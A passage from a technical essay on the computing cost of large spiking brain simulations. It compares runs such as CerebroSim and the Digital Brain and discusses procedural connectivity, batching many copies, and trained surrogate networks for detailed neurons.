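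Golosio and colleagues do not report the program's utilisation, but a rough estimate puts it below 0.01%. Suppose that each neuron needs six operations per step of 0.1 milliseconds, as in the previous section, and each synaptic event needs one. Even if the neurons fire ten times per second, a simulated second takes only about 490 billion FLOP. The program took 15 seconds to do that work, which is 33 billion FLOP/s. A V100 has 5,120 arithmetic units, each of which can do a multiplication and an addition 1.53 billion times per second, so 32 V100s can do about 500 trillion FLOP/s.

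The second test was a random network in which every neuron has 11,250 incoming synapses. Golosio and colleagues increased its size in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 NVIDIA A100s. They describe the exchange of spikes between nodes as the main bottleneck in large simulations of point neurons, and GPU memory as the limit on size. Each A100 held 2.53 billion synapses in 64 gigabytes, or about 25 bytes per synapse. The program can save GPU memory by moving some of its lookup tables to the host processors' memory, but then it runs more slowly.

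The computing centre's rules did not allow larger runs, so Golosio and colleagues estimated what would happen on more nodes. They had four GPUs build their own shares of a much larger network, as if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest, and measured the memory use and construction time. They concluded that JUPITER, a new German supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex.

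Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes this as a demonstration on JUPITER, but the paper by Golosio and colleagues reports no run on that machine, only an extrapolation from others. The extrapolation covers only whether the network would fit and how long it would take to build, because the four GPUs never simulated any activity in it. How fast a network of this size would run on JUPITER is still unknown.

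### The runs compared

The following table adds three older simulations from a survey by Lu and colleagues. Two ran on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, and the third on Shoubu, an energy-efficient Japanese machine. A dash means no figure is available.

| Simulation | Neurons and synapses | Machine | Slowdown factor | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST network, 2014 | 1.86 billion point neurons, 11.1 trillion synapses | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,481 | – |
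| Layered cortex, 2019 | 6.04 billion point neurons, 24.5 trillion synapses | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 322 | – |
| Cat-sized cerebellum, 2019 | 1 billion neurons | Shoubu, 1,280 processors | 0.78 | – |
| Digital Brain, 2023 | 86 billion point neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | below 1.7% |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million point neurons, 24.2 billion synapses | 32 V100 GPUs | 15 | below 0.01% (estimate) |
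| Random network, 2025 | 230 million point neurons, 2.59 trillion synapses | 1,024 A100 GPUs | – | – |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million multi-compartment neurons, 26 billion synapses | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 | 1.5% |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion point neurons, 100 trillion synapses | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – | 1.1% |

The two runs on the K computer show that a simulation's speed depends little on the machine's peak performance. The later one had more than twice as many synapses and used fewer nodes, but ran almost eight times as fast. Better software explains some of this, but the models also differed. The later model connected neurons according to their distance, which keeps more of the traffic local. The 2014 run appears to have used the standard NEST test network for conventional processors, which includes synapses that change their weights.

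Slowdown factors also depend on the time step. The Digital Brain advances in steps of one millisecond, ten times as long as the steps in the K computer runs and the macaque model. It therefore took 65 milliseconds per step, compared with 32 for the layered cortex of 2019. With the shorter step, it might have run several hundred times slower than real time, though some of the work, such as delivering the spikes, would not have increased in proportion to the number of steps.

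Only the cat-sized cerebellum ran faster than real time. It too used steps of one millisecond, and the cerebellum is unusually easy to simulate because its anatomy repeats the same pattern many times and it has few synapses per neuron, which Lu and colleagues put at 85 on average. A human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, still took 416 seconds per simulated second on the K computer.

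### What does one percent mean?

CerebroSim used about 1% of the machine's arithmetic capacity, but better programming could probably speed it up by much less than 100 times, because memory speed may have been the limit. Each LineShine node has two processors, each with fast memory that can deliver about 4 terabytes per second. The program did 1.33 trillion FLOP/s per node, so if the memory was delivering its maximum of 8 terabytes per second, the program did 0.17 FLOP per byte. That is between the previous section's estimates of about 0.06 for delivering spikes and 0.3 for updating simple neurons, so the memory could plausibly have been working at its limit.

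Feng and colleagues do not report how much of the bandwidth they used, so this remains a possibility. They do describe spike delivery as limited mainly by memory, and found that it ran faster when they moved the synapses and their index into the fast memory. A program already at the bandwidth limit can speed up only by moving fewer bytes. The Digital Brain shows that not every simulation reaches that limit.

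The need for memory also lowers utilisation. Researchers often need a large machine just to store the model, and that machine comes with a lot of arithmetic capacity that the simulation may not use. The Digital Brain's 14,012 GPUs have 224 terabytes of memory in total, which is less than five bytes per synapse. Lu and colleagues say that memory, not arithmetic, limited the number of neurons per GPU. CerebroSim needs at least 4,608 nodes to hold the whole model.

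The percentages are also hard to compare. Lu and colleagues count the additions and multiplications in their equations, while the figure for the mouse cortex is an estimate. The estimate above for the macaque model includes only the minimum arithmetic, so it does not show that NEST is a hundred times less efficient than CerebroSim. A program can raise its utilisation by doing useless work, such as multiplying by the zeros in a full matrix.

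It also matters whether a comparison uses a machine's peak speed or the speed the program reaches. The Digital Brain had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and ran on GPUs with a combined peak of roughly a tenth of an exascale machine's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The program itself did at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 0.2% of an exascale machine's peak. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, compare the synapse count with the peak speed and conclude that today's largest computers are about powerful enough to model every synapse. This works as a rule of thumb for the size of machine needed, because memory and bandwidth tend to grow along with peak speed, but it does not measure the arithmetic in a brain simulation.

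Despite these uncertainties, these brain simulations use a much smaller share of their machines' peak speed than artificial networks do. Big AI training runs mostly use between a fifth and a little over half of peak, roughly 15 to 50 times the share that CerebroSim and the mouse cortex simulation reached.

### How close are these models to real brains?

These runs show that computers can simulate networks this large, but nobody has shown that any of the models works like the brain it represents. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a working simulation "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The simulated mouse cortex cannot learn, has no neuromodulators (the slower chemical signals that change how cells respond) and receives only crude sensory input. Arkhipov said much better models would need far more experimental data than researchers have now.

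Some published checks test only the software. Golosio and colleagues compared their program with an earlier version on firing rates, the irregularity of spike timing and the correlations between neurons. Lu and colleagues simulated part of a network on both GPUs and conventional processors and got identical spike times. These tests show that a program solves its equations correctly, but the equations or the wiring could still be wrong.

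Lu and colleagues also compared the Digital Brain with a person's brain. They scanned someone who was rating emotional pictures, using blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity, and adjusted the model's synapses until its simulated blood-oxygen signal followed the scans. The correlation between the two signals averaged 0.75 across the cortex. The researchers then used the model's activity to predict the person's ratings, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the actual ratings.

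This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The model's signal resembled the person's partly because Lu and colleagues had fitted the model to scans from the same task and fed signals derived from those scans into three of its regions. A method that had learned to read ratings from the real scans would therefore probably work to some extent on a close copy of them. A stronger test would be to predict the response to a new task without refitting the model. Lu and colleagues also fitted groups of neurons rather than individual cells, so many different synapse settings might have matched the scans equally well.

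The evidence for CerebroSim is even thinner. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four blocks of the cortex. Firing is steady in a normal version of the model and more irregular and clustered in a version meant to represent epilepsy. They acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations doesn't appear to match brain scans, and hope better models of blood flow will resolve the mismatch.

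Whether a model is the size of a human brain depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses. CerebroSim and the Digital Brain both have 86 billion neurons, but one has twice as many synapses as the other. Wang and Aimone put the human total at about 10¹⁵ synapses, ten times the number in CerebroSim. Golosio and colleagues imply about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ for the cortex alone. If the higher estimates are right, a complete model would need several times as much memory for its synapses as these models do, and more time to deliver each spike.

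Greater realism would make the simulations slower in other ways. Wang and Aimone say future models will need learning, branching dendrites and synapses that release their chemicals at random. So far, communication through synapses has taken more effort than updating neurons, but they think learning and dendrites could eventually reverse this. More varied neurons would also make the work of the Digital Brain's GPUs less regular.

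Realistic models would also have to simulate longer periods. Learning takes seconds or longer, and growing new neurons and rewiring synapses take months. Some features of epilepsy appear within a short simulation, but many other neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. Wang and Aimone therefore want simulations that run much faster than real time. The Digital Brain's best speed is 65 times slower than real time, so simulating one month would take more than five years.

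## Can a brain simulation be rewritten in a more regular form?

Programmers can speed up a brain simulation without changing its neuron model if they find a more efficient way to compute the same result. Some methods replace memory access with arithmetic, because GPUs have spare arithmetic capacity, and others let several calculations share the same data. All these methods assume some regularity in the model, which a real brain may not have.

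### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

Most large models have random wiring. The modeller sets rules, such as a 10% chance that any neuron in one population connects to any neuron in another, and a pseudo-random number generator produces the connections. Its output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. Simulators typically draw all the connections, weights and delays before the run and look them up in huge tables during it, according to *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*. *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023) describes a way to build these tables directly in a GPU's memory, which shortens setup but doesn't save memory.

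Procedural connectivity removes the need to store most of the synapse tables. The program stores only the rules for generating synapses and a seed for each neuron. Whenever a neuron fires, the program restarts the random number generator from that neuron's seed, draws its targets, weights and delays, delivers the spike and discards the list. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so the neuron has the same synapses each time it fires.

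Drawing the targets can be quick. If the connection probability is p, the program doesn't need to test every possible target. It can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and jump ahead to the next target by

gap = ln u / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If p is 0.1 and u is 0.5, the formula gives 6.6, so the program skips six neurons and connects to the seventh. In the version described in *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation*, each neuron instead has a fixed number of targets, which the program picks evenly from the whole population. The paper credits the general idea to Lytton and colleagues.

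Izhikevich used the method in 2005 to simulate 100 billion neurons with almost 10¹⁵ synapses. His account, *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, says that he ran the model on 27 processors and that one simulated second took 50 days, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time. He could not have stored the synapses, because even at one byte each they would have taken up about 37 terabytes per processor.

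Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, brought the method to GPUs by adding it to the simulator GeNN. They ran the macaque visual cortex model, with its 24.2 billion synapses, on a single GPU. The model would take up about 600 gigabytes at the 25 bytes per synapse that the GPU version of NEST needs. The simulation ran up to 35% faster than an earlier one that used more than 1,000 supercomputer nodes.

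That supercomputer, an IBM Blue Gene/Q, was old. Knight said in Bio-IT World's *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (2021) that the latest supercomputers were much faster than both the Blue Gene/Q and the single GPU because they had more memory per node. He estimated that the GPU method used about a tenth of the energy of the newest supercomputer.

Replacing memory with arithmetic can be worthwhile on an H100. A stored synapse takes up about nine bytes. By the earlier figures, the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units can do about 180 operations in the time it takes to read nine bytes from main memory, which should be enough to generate a few random numbers. But the program must still add each weight to a scattered buffer slot, so procedural connectivity removes only nine of the roughly 17 bytes that a synaptic event moves, or nine of 73 if the GPU has to fetch and return a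 whole 32-byte block for every slot. It saves a lot of memory capacity, but only about an eighth to a half of the memory traffic for delivering spikes.

CerebroSim also has a version of this method. Feng and colleagues tested it on 144 nodes with a model of about 0.78% of the brain's regions. They first shortened the index so that each process lists only the neurons that have targets on it, which cut memory use to 65% of the original. Regenerating the synapses as well cut it to 21.8%. They report a negligible effect on running time, partly because they used the processor's matrix circuits, which a brain simulation otherwise barely uses, to scramble the bits of the random numbers by multiplying integers.

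### Measured wiring and learned weights

Procedural connectivity can regenerate synapses only if the wiring follows a rule, so it can represent a typical brain but can't emulate a particular one. Mapping a particular brain's connections produces a list that no short seed will reproduce. If a human brain's wiring were as unpredictable as a random network with the same number of neurons and synapses, recording the target of each synapse would take about 28 bits, or some 350 terabytes for the whole brain. Real wiring is more predictable because nearby neurons are more likely to be connected. Among neighbours with a 10% chance of connection, about five bits per synapse would be enough. A program could therefore compress a measured brain considerably, but it would still have to store the connections.

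Learning causes a similar problem, because the seed gives only a synapse's initial weight, which learning then changes depending on the spikes that pass through the synapse. Feng and colleagues regenerate only synapses with fixed weights. Izhikevich's human-sized model had no learning either, although the smaller model it was based on did, according to *large brain simulations*, a web page about his work. *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) reports that in models that learn, stored synapse data take up most of a GPU's memory. A program could regenerate the targets and store only the weights, but 10¹⁴ one-byte weights would still occupy 100 terabytes, and the program would have to read a weight for every synaptic event and often write it back.

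Some models also let synapses form and disappear. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) describes a method in which weak synapses are more likely to disappear than strong ones, so the wiring depends on what the network has learned. The program keeps one bit for every possible pair of neurons, recording whether they are connected. These bits would take up about 740 megabytes for the cortical microcircuit but about 10²¹ bytes for a human brain, so a model of that size would need a more compact record.

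### Using the brain's delays

Large simulations also lose time when processors exchange spikes. If a spike takes 10 milliseconds to reach its target in the brain, a simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds has 100 steps in which to send it across the computer's network. In CerebroSim's model, spikes sent between processes have an average delay of 76 steps, although some have a delay of only one step.

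CerebroSim first sends the spikes that are due in the current step, then uses spare network capacity to send later ones early. The receiving process holds an early spike until the step when it is due, so the results stay the same. CerebroSim also passes spikes through intermediate processes, which combine those going to the same next stop into larger packets. Compared with standard communication software, which sent every spike to every process, this improved the performance of the whole simulation by 59 to 262%.

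Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, found that transferring data was only a small part of what NEST's timers recorded as communication. Processes spent most of that time waiting for the slowest one to finish its calculations. Suppose a process needs an average time μ for each step, with a standard deviation of σ. If all processes must wait for the slowest at every step, then S steps take

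S × (μ + ξσ)

where ξ is the number of standard deviations by which the slowest process typically exceeds the average. It grows with the number of processes. If they wait for one another only once every D steps, a process that is slow in one step may catch up in the next, and the total time falls to

S × (μ + ξσ/√D)

With D = 10, the waiting time should fall by 68%.

The brain's layout allows longer intervals between spike exchanges. Within a cortical area, a spike can arrive after only 0.1 milliseconds. Between areas it usually takes several milliseconds, because the areas can be tens of millimetres apart and fibres between the macaque's visual areas conduct signals at about 3.5 metres per second. Lober and colleagues put each area on its own process and set a minimum delay of one millisecond between areas, so the processes had to exchange spikes only once every ten steps.

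The first test used an artificial network of up to 128 areas of equal size, with one area per node. On 128 nodes, the slowdown factor fell from 22.7 to 15.7. Data exchange took 76% less time because sending a few large messages is more efficient than sending many small ones. Spike delivery took 25% less time because all of a neuron's synapses within its own area were now on one process, where the program could read more of them in a continuous stretch. Waiting time fell by 48% instead of the predicted 68% because slow processes tended to stay slow for thousands of steps.

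Real brain areas differ in size, which reduces the benefit. In the macaque model, the primary visual cortex has 53% more neurons than the average area and produces about 68% more spikes, so the processes simulating other areas have to wait for the one simulating it. On the JURECA-DC supercomputer the new arrangement still gave a 42% speedup, but on SuperMUC-NG, whose nodes have fewer cores, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Lober and colleagues ran the model in a calm state. In its more realistic state, areas sometimes produce bursts of simultaneous spikes, which would make the imbalance worse.

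The GPU version of NEST also keeps each area together. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* reports a run of the same model with one area on each of 32 GPUs. On average, only about 3% of an area's spikes had to go to other areas. Simulating one second took 6.5 seconds in the calm state and 15.3 in the more realistic one. The CPU version of NEST, which spread each area over all 32 of its nodes, took 15.6 and 47.9 seconds. The hardware differed too, but the paper attributes the gain mainly to faster communication.

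Methods like these make simulations up to about 3.6 times as fast. They work because brains have dense local wiring and slow long-distance connections, so the methods should remain useful for models that include learning or measured wiring. But they leave the arithmetic units about as idle as before, because each spike still leads to thousands of scattered additions.

### Repetition in the anatomy

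Parts of some brains repeat the same wiring at many positions, much as a convolutional layer repeats its filter. A fly's eye consists of hundreds of small units in a hexagonal grid. A column of neurons behind each unit processes signals from one point in the fly's field of view. The columns contain largely the same types of cells, connected in the same pattern.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used this in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections, based on maps of the fly's brain. All neurons of a type share the same electrical properties, and the connections between two types follow the same pattern in every column. This left only 734 unknown numbers, which the researchers set by training the network to detect motion in videos. Many of the model's neurons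 then responded like those recorded in real flies.

Because the weights repeat from column to column, calculating the network's activity is much like computing a convolution. The model's neurons also pass on continuous signals rather than spikes, as many neurons in the fly's visual system do, so the program can update every connection at every step in a fixed order. The main assumption is that the columns are identical, which is only approximately true of a real fly.

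Mammalian cortex seems repetitive too. Lober and colleagues note that its local circuits look very similar whether they process sights or sounds or plan movements. The human cortex covers about a quarter of a square metre, or 250,000 patches the size of the microcircuit model. If every patch were an exact copy, a program could store the local synapses of one patch and apply them to all 250,000 at once, far more than the roughly 300 inputs an H100 needs to keep its tensor cores busy.

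However, the patches resemble one another only statistically. In the fly, the types and relative positions of two neurons are often enough to tell whether they are connected, but in the cortex they give only a probability, such as 10%, and a neuron in one patch has no exact counterpart in the next. About half of a neuron's connections lead to distant places, which differ from area to area. If a modeller gave all patches the same weights, a patch of motor cortex would process its input exactly as a patch of visual cortex does. The cortex's repetition therefore suits procedural connectivity, which needs only a common rule, much better than convolution, which needs common weights.

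### Running many copies of one brain

A program could also reuse weights by simulating many copies of the same brain at once. If the copies have identical synapses but receive different inputs, the program can process them as a batch. The vector that records which neurons have fired becomes a matrix with one column per copy, so the program multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

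The dense matrix for the microcircuit occupies 12 gigabytes, and an H100 needs about 3.6 milliseconds to read it. The multiplication for one copy takes the tensor cores only 0.012 milliseconds, so reading the matrix and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 300 copies. The following table gives the ideal speeds, which ignore differences in delay between synapses. The last column is the number of copies divided by the slowdown factor.

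| Copies | Slowdown factor of each copy | Share of peak FLOP/s | Simulated seconds per second, all copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 36 | 34% | 2.8 |
| 300 | 36 | 100% | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 8.3 |

With 300 copies, the brain simulation uses the GPU as fully as a large artificial network does, but nearly all of the arithmetic is still multiplication by zero. An event-driven program moves about 32 to 86 gigabytes for each simulated second of one microcircuit, counting both spike delivery and neuron updates. If it used the H100's full bandwidth, it could simulate roughly 40 to 100 seconds of activity per second across all copies, at least five times as much as the dense method. It would use only a tiny fraction of the GPU's peak FLOP/s, so high utilisation is a poor goal in itself.

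An event-driven program could also try to share data among copies, by reading a neuron's list of synapses once and using it for every copy in which that neuron has just fired. In the microcircuit, a neuron fires in about one step in 3,100. Even with 3,100 copies, the program would use each list about once per step on average, so it would gain little from sharing. Using each list ten times per step would take about 31,000 copies, and their spike buffers alone, at 19 megabytes per copy, would fill about 600 gigabytes.

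The same reasoning underlies one estimate of the hardware needed to run an artificial network the size of a human brain. The estimate assumes 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses storing about five bits each, or 125 terabytes in total, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. A single GPU from 2021 could do roughly that much arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding the network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, which together could do enough arithmetic for about 1,000 copies. Each copy would run at roughly the speed of a brain, and adding GPUs would allow more copies without making each one faster.

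Sharing the weights also keeps power use manageable. By the same estimate, moving all the weights from memory to the processors 100 times per second would take about 300 kilowatts. Divided among 1,000 copies, that is 300 watts each, out of a total allowance of about one kilowatt per copy. For comparison, a human brain uses about 20 watts.

This argument holds when every copy of a network uses every weight at every update, as is usual in artificial networks, but not for copies of a spiking brain. If each neuron fires once per second and the program takes steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a given neuron fires on average only once every ten steps across 1,000 copies. The copies would share the memory that stores the synapses, but they would hardly ever share the work of reading them.

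As the copies learned, their weights would diverge, and soon they could no longer share even memory. A program could store one common set of weights plus each copy's differences from it. But if 1% of the synapses in each of 300 copies had changed, the differences would equal three full sets of weights, and a dense program would read about four times as much data at each step. Once most synapses had changed, every copy would need its own matrix, and batching would no longer help. Applying one combined correction to all the copies, as in training an artificial network, would keep them identical, but they would no longer learn individually.

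Batching is therefore most useful for experiments in which the synapses stay fixed, such as showing one model many different stimuli. Researchers already run models repeatedly to see how much the results vary. For example, the comparison of the two versions of NEST ran each one ten times, but the runs used different seeds for the random wiring, so they couldn't have shared their weights.

### Dividing up a single neuron

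Models with detailed neurons present a different problem, because a single neuron is difficult to divide among cores. Each segment of a neuron exchanges current with its neighbours, so the program usually solves the equations for all segments' new voltages together to keep the simulation stable with reasonably long time steps. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had so few neurons per core that it could hardly have used more nodes without dividing single neurons.

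The standard procedure, the Hines method, starts at the tips of the branches and works towards the cell body, eliminating one segment's equation at a time. It then works back outwards, calculating the voltages. Each segment's equation can be eliminated only after those farther out on its branch, but separate branches can be processed in parallel until they meet.

*A GPU-based computational framework that bridges neuron simulation and artificial intelligence* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepDendrite, a simulator that uses this freedom. At each stage, the program gives its threads the segments farthest from the cell body among those ready for processing. For example, a neuron might have 15 segments: the cell body, two branches attached to it, four branches attached to those, and eight tips. One thread needs 15 stages to process them all. Four threads need five stages, two for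 the tips and one for each of the three remaining levels.

Zhang and colleagues proved that their schedule needs the fewest possible stages for a given number of threads. They also rearranged the data so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses. On a GPU, the method solved the equations 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the serial Hines method on a conventional processor. Part of that gain comes from the hardware, since the comparison is between a whole GPU and a single thread. The method also relies on the neuron's shape staying the same, which lets the program work out the schedule once and reuse it at every step. This is much safer to assume than that columns are identical or weights are fixed.

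Jaxley, a simulator by Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025), runs detailed neurons on JAX, a software library made for artificial neural networks. On a GPU, it can run up to about 100 times as fast as the standard simulator NEURON when the model is large or many parameter settings run side by side. In one test, simulating 0.2 seconds of activity in a network of 2,000 detailed neurons and a million synapses took 21 seconds, about 100 times slower than real time.

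Jaxley's greater advantage is in fitting a model to data. The simulation is differentiable, so the program can work backwards through it, as backpropagation does, to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the result. For the network of 2,000 neurons, it did this for 3.2 million parameters in 144 seconds. Changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the simulation would have taken about two years. Researchers can therefore train a detailed neuron model with the methods they use for artificial networks, while keeping its biological equations.

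## Can trained networks replace the equations of neurons and circuits?

Jaxley keeps a neuron's equations and trains their parameters. Researchers can also replace the equations with an artificial network trained to give the same outputs for the same inputs. This surrogate network can consist of large, regular matrix multiplications even if the original equations do not.

To make a surrogate, researchers run a detailed neuron model on many random patterns of input spikes and record its voltage and output spikes. They train a network to predict both from the input, test it on new patterns, and then run it in place of the equations. Some researchers train the network on recordings from living cells instead.

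### A seven-layer copy of one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, copied a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex. The model has 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. The researchers put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each segment of the dendrites, for a total of 1,278 synapses. Together, these carried at most as many spikes as 8,000 excitatory synapses each active once per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each active four times per second.

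The surrogate is a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters to the recent past at every millisecond to predict the cell's voltage and the probability of a spike. It needed seven layers of 128 units each to fit the cell well. The version published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers.

The network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. For spikes, its AUC was 0.9911, which is the chance that it rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random one without. Even with a score this high, the network can predict many false spikes, because the cell fires only about once per second and nearly every millisecond is silent. At the threshold the researchers chose, it wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two per second, which is twice the cell's firing rate. Some of these errors may be near misses, since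 a spike predicted one millisecond late also counts as wrong.

The network needed most of its depth because of NMDA receptors, which are channels at excitatory synapses. They let current through only if the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units predicted its output equally well. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, a network with one hidden unit was enough.

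ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a web page from the researchers' institute, describes one cortical neuron as equivalent to about 600 to 900 artificial ones. This makes the surrogate sound cheaper than it is, because each unit in its first layer has about 45,000 weights. Carlsmith worked out the cost from the published code, in which each filter covers 35 milliseconds:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps

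other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

This comes to roughly 20 million FLOP per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron in real time. For the 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not consider this strong evidence that a brain simulation needs that much computing, partly because a smaller network might work just as well.

The equations probably need less arithmetic than this surrogate. The 1,278 inputs imply 639 dendritic segments. At Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP for each Hodgkin–Huxley compartment, simulating them would take about 0.8 million FLOP per millisecond. Cremonesi and Schürmann counted 8.5 million for their detailed neuron. By these estimates, the surrogate does 2 to 25 times as many operations as the equations, yet Beniaguev and colleagues report that it ran several orders of magnitude faster. If these counts are about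 right, the surrogate was faster because it did its operations more efficiently.

### Smaller surrogates

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the first surrogate was so large because convolutional networks are poorly suited to modelling neurons. A neuron's state carries over from one moment to the next, whereas a convolutional network computes the effects of past inputs from a long window of spikes.

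Their model, the ELM neuron, has about 20 memory units. Each input spike leaves a trace that decays over a few milliseconds. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer takes in all the traces and the current memory values, and calculates an update Δm for each unit. The unit then changes by the rule

m_new = κm + λ(1 − κ)Δm

Here κ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the unit's value decays, and λ sets how strongly it responds. The integrate-and-fire neuron's voltage follows a rule of the same form, so the ELM neuron is roughly a set of leaky voltages joined by a small trained network. Training sets each unit's decay rate. Time constants of about 25 milliseconds worked best, a typical value in models of cortical membranes.

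A second version, the Branch-ELM, adds up neighbouring inputs on 45 artificial branches and passes only the 45 sums to the small network. The table compares surrogates of the same cell that reached the same accuracy (an AUC of about 0.991). The FLOP figures for the last three assume one multiplication and one addition for each trained number, plus the operations needed to update the traces.

| Surrogate | Trained numbers | FLOP per simulated millisecond |
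|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 20 million |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | 530,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 110,000 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,104 | 20,000 |

The Branch-ELM needs about 1,000 times less arithmetic than the first surrogate, and 40 to 400 times less than the estimates for the equations. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s instead of 2 × 10²¹, so Carlsmith was right to doubt the higher figure. A simple integrate-and-fire model fitted to the same data reached an AUC of only 0.912, so the extra complexity does improve the predictions.

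Carlsmith also gives a theoretical reason to expect small surrogates. Dendrites form a tree, so inputs can combine only where branches meet, and a tree can't have more junctions than inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function takes 1,010 FLOP. Giving it ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises this to 1,120. The success of the Branch-ELM fits this argument, because the model simply adds up the inputs on each branch. But it works only if the modeller knows which synapses are neighbours. When Spieler and colleagues ignored the order of the inputs, the predictions became worse.

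Human neurons may need larger surrogates than rat neurons do. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks trained on a human cell with networks trained on a rat cell, both from the upper layers of the cortex. Networks with 128 units per layer predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every network depth tested. The paper attributes this to the human cell's larger dendritic tree and to its NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage.

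### When is a surrogate faster?

Suppose the equations take Fₑ operations and the computer performs them at a speed of Rₑ FLOP/s, while the surrogate takes Fₛ operations at a speed of Rₛ. The surrogate is faster if

Fₛ/Fₑ < Rₛ/Rₑ

When both programs run on the same machine, Rₛ/Rₑ is the ratio of their utilisations. A surrogate that does ten times as much arithmetic as the equations takes the same time to run if its utilisation is ten times as high.

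The detailed neuron that Cremonesi and Schürmann analysed moves 31 gigabytes of data per simulated second. At full memory bandwidth, an H100 could run 108 such neurons in real time, using 0.09% of its tensor cores' peak throughput. The seven-layer surrogate needs about 2.4 times as much arithmetic per neuron. But if it reaches 40% of peak, the GPU does about 440 times as many operations per second and can run 20,000 neurons in real time, nearly 190 times as many as with the detailed model.

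This advantage depends on all the neurons sharing one set of weights, which lets the GPU process them as a batch. If every neuron had its own surrogate, the GPU would have to read 18 megabytes of weights per neuron for each simulated millisecond.

| Method | FLOP per neuron per simulated second | Data moved | Neurons in real time | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 8.5 billion | 31 GB | 108 | 0.09% |
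| Seven-layer network, separate weights | 20 billion | 18 GB | 180 | 0.4% |
| Seven-layer network, shared weights | 20 billion | 0.14 GB | 20,000 | 40% |
| Branch-ELM, shared weights | 20 million | 0.01 GB | 330,000 | 0.7% |

These ideal figures leave out spike delivery, and a program that keeps data in the cache for several steps could run the equations faster. With separate weights, the seven-layer network is hardly better than the equations. The Branch-ELM is the fastest of the four even though it uses less than 1% of the tensor cores' peak. Its traces need more memory traffic than arithmetic, but the total work is so small that this hardly matters.

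*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) combined biophysical equations with a trained network and measured how the network's size affected the speed of the resulting hybrid models. With 32 to 128 units in each of the network's layers, they ran 6 to 10 times as fast as a full model with 154 compartments. With 256 units or more, the network took up most of the running time and the speedup shrank.

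Neurons within many existing brain models could share weights. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues, 2022) points out that an Allen Institute model of the mouse visual cortex contains only 114 different neuron models, some with thousands of copies, so it would need only 114 surrogates. The copies can still have synapses of different strengths, because the program can include each synapse's strength in the input. In a real brain, however, no two neurons have the same shape.

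*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial solution. Its surrogate receives the input current and six numbers that describe the individual neuron, such as the typical height of its spikes, so one set of weights can represent many neurons. The researchers trained one network for each of three types of human inhibitory neuron, and the largest covers 810 model variants of 16 cells.

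### Measured speed and errors

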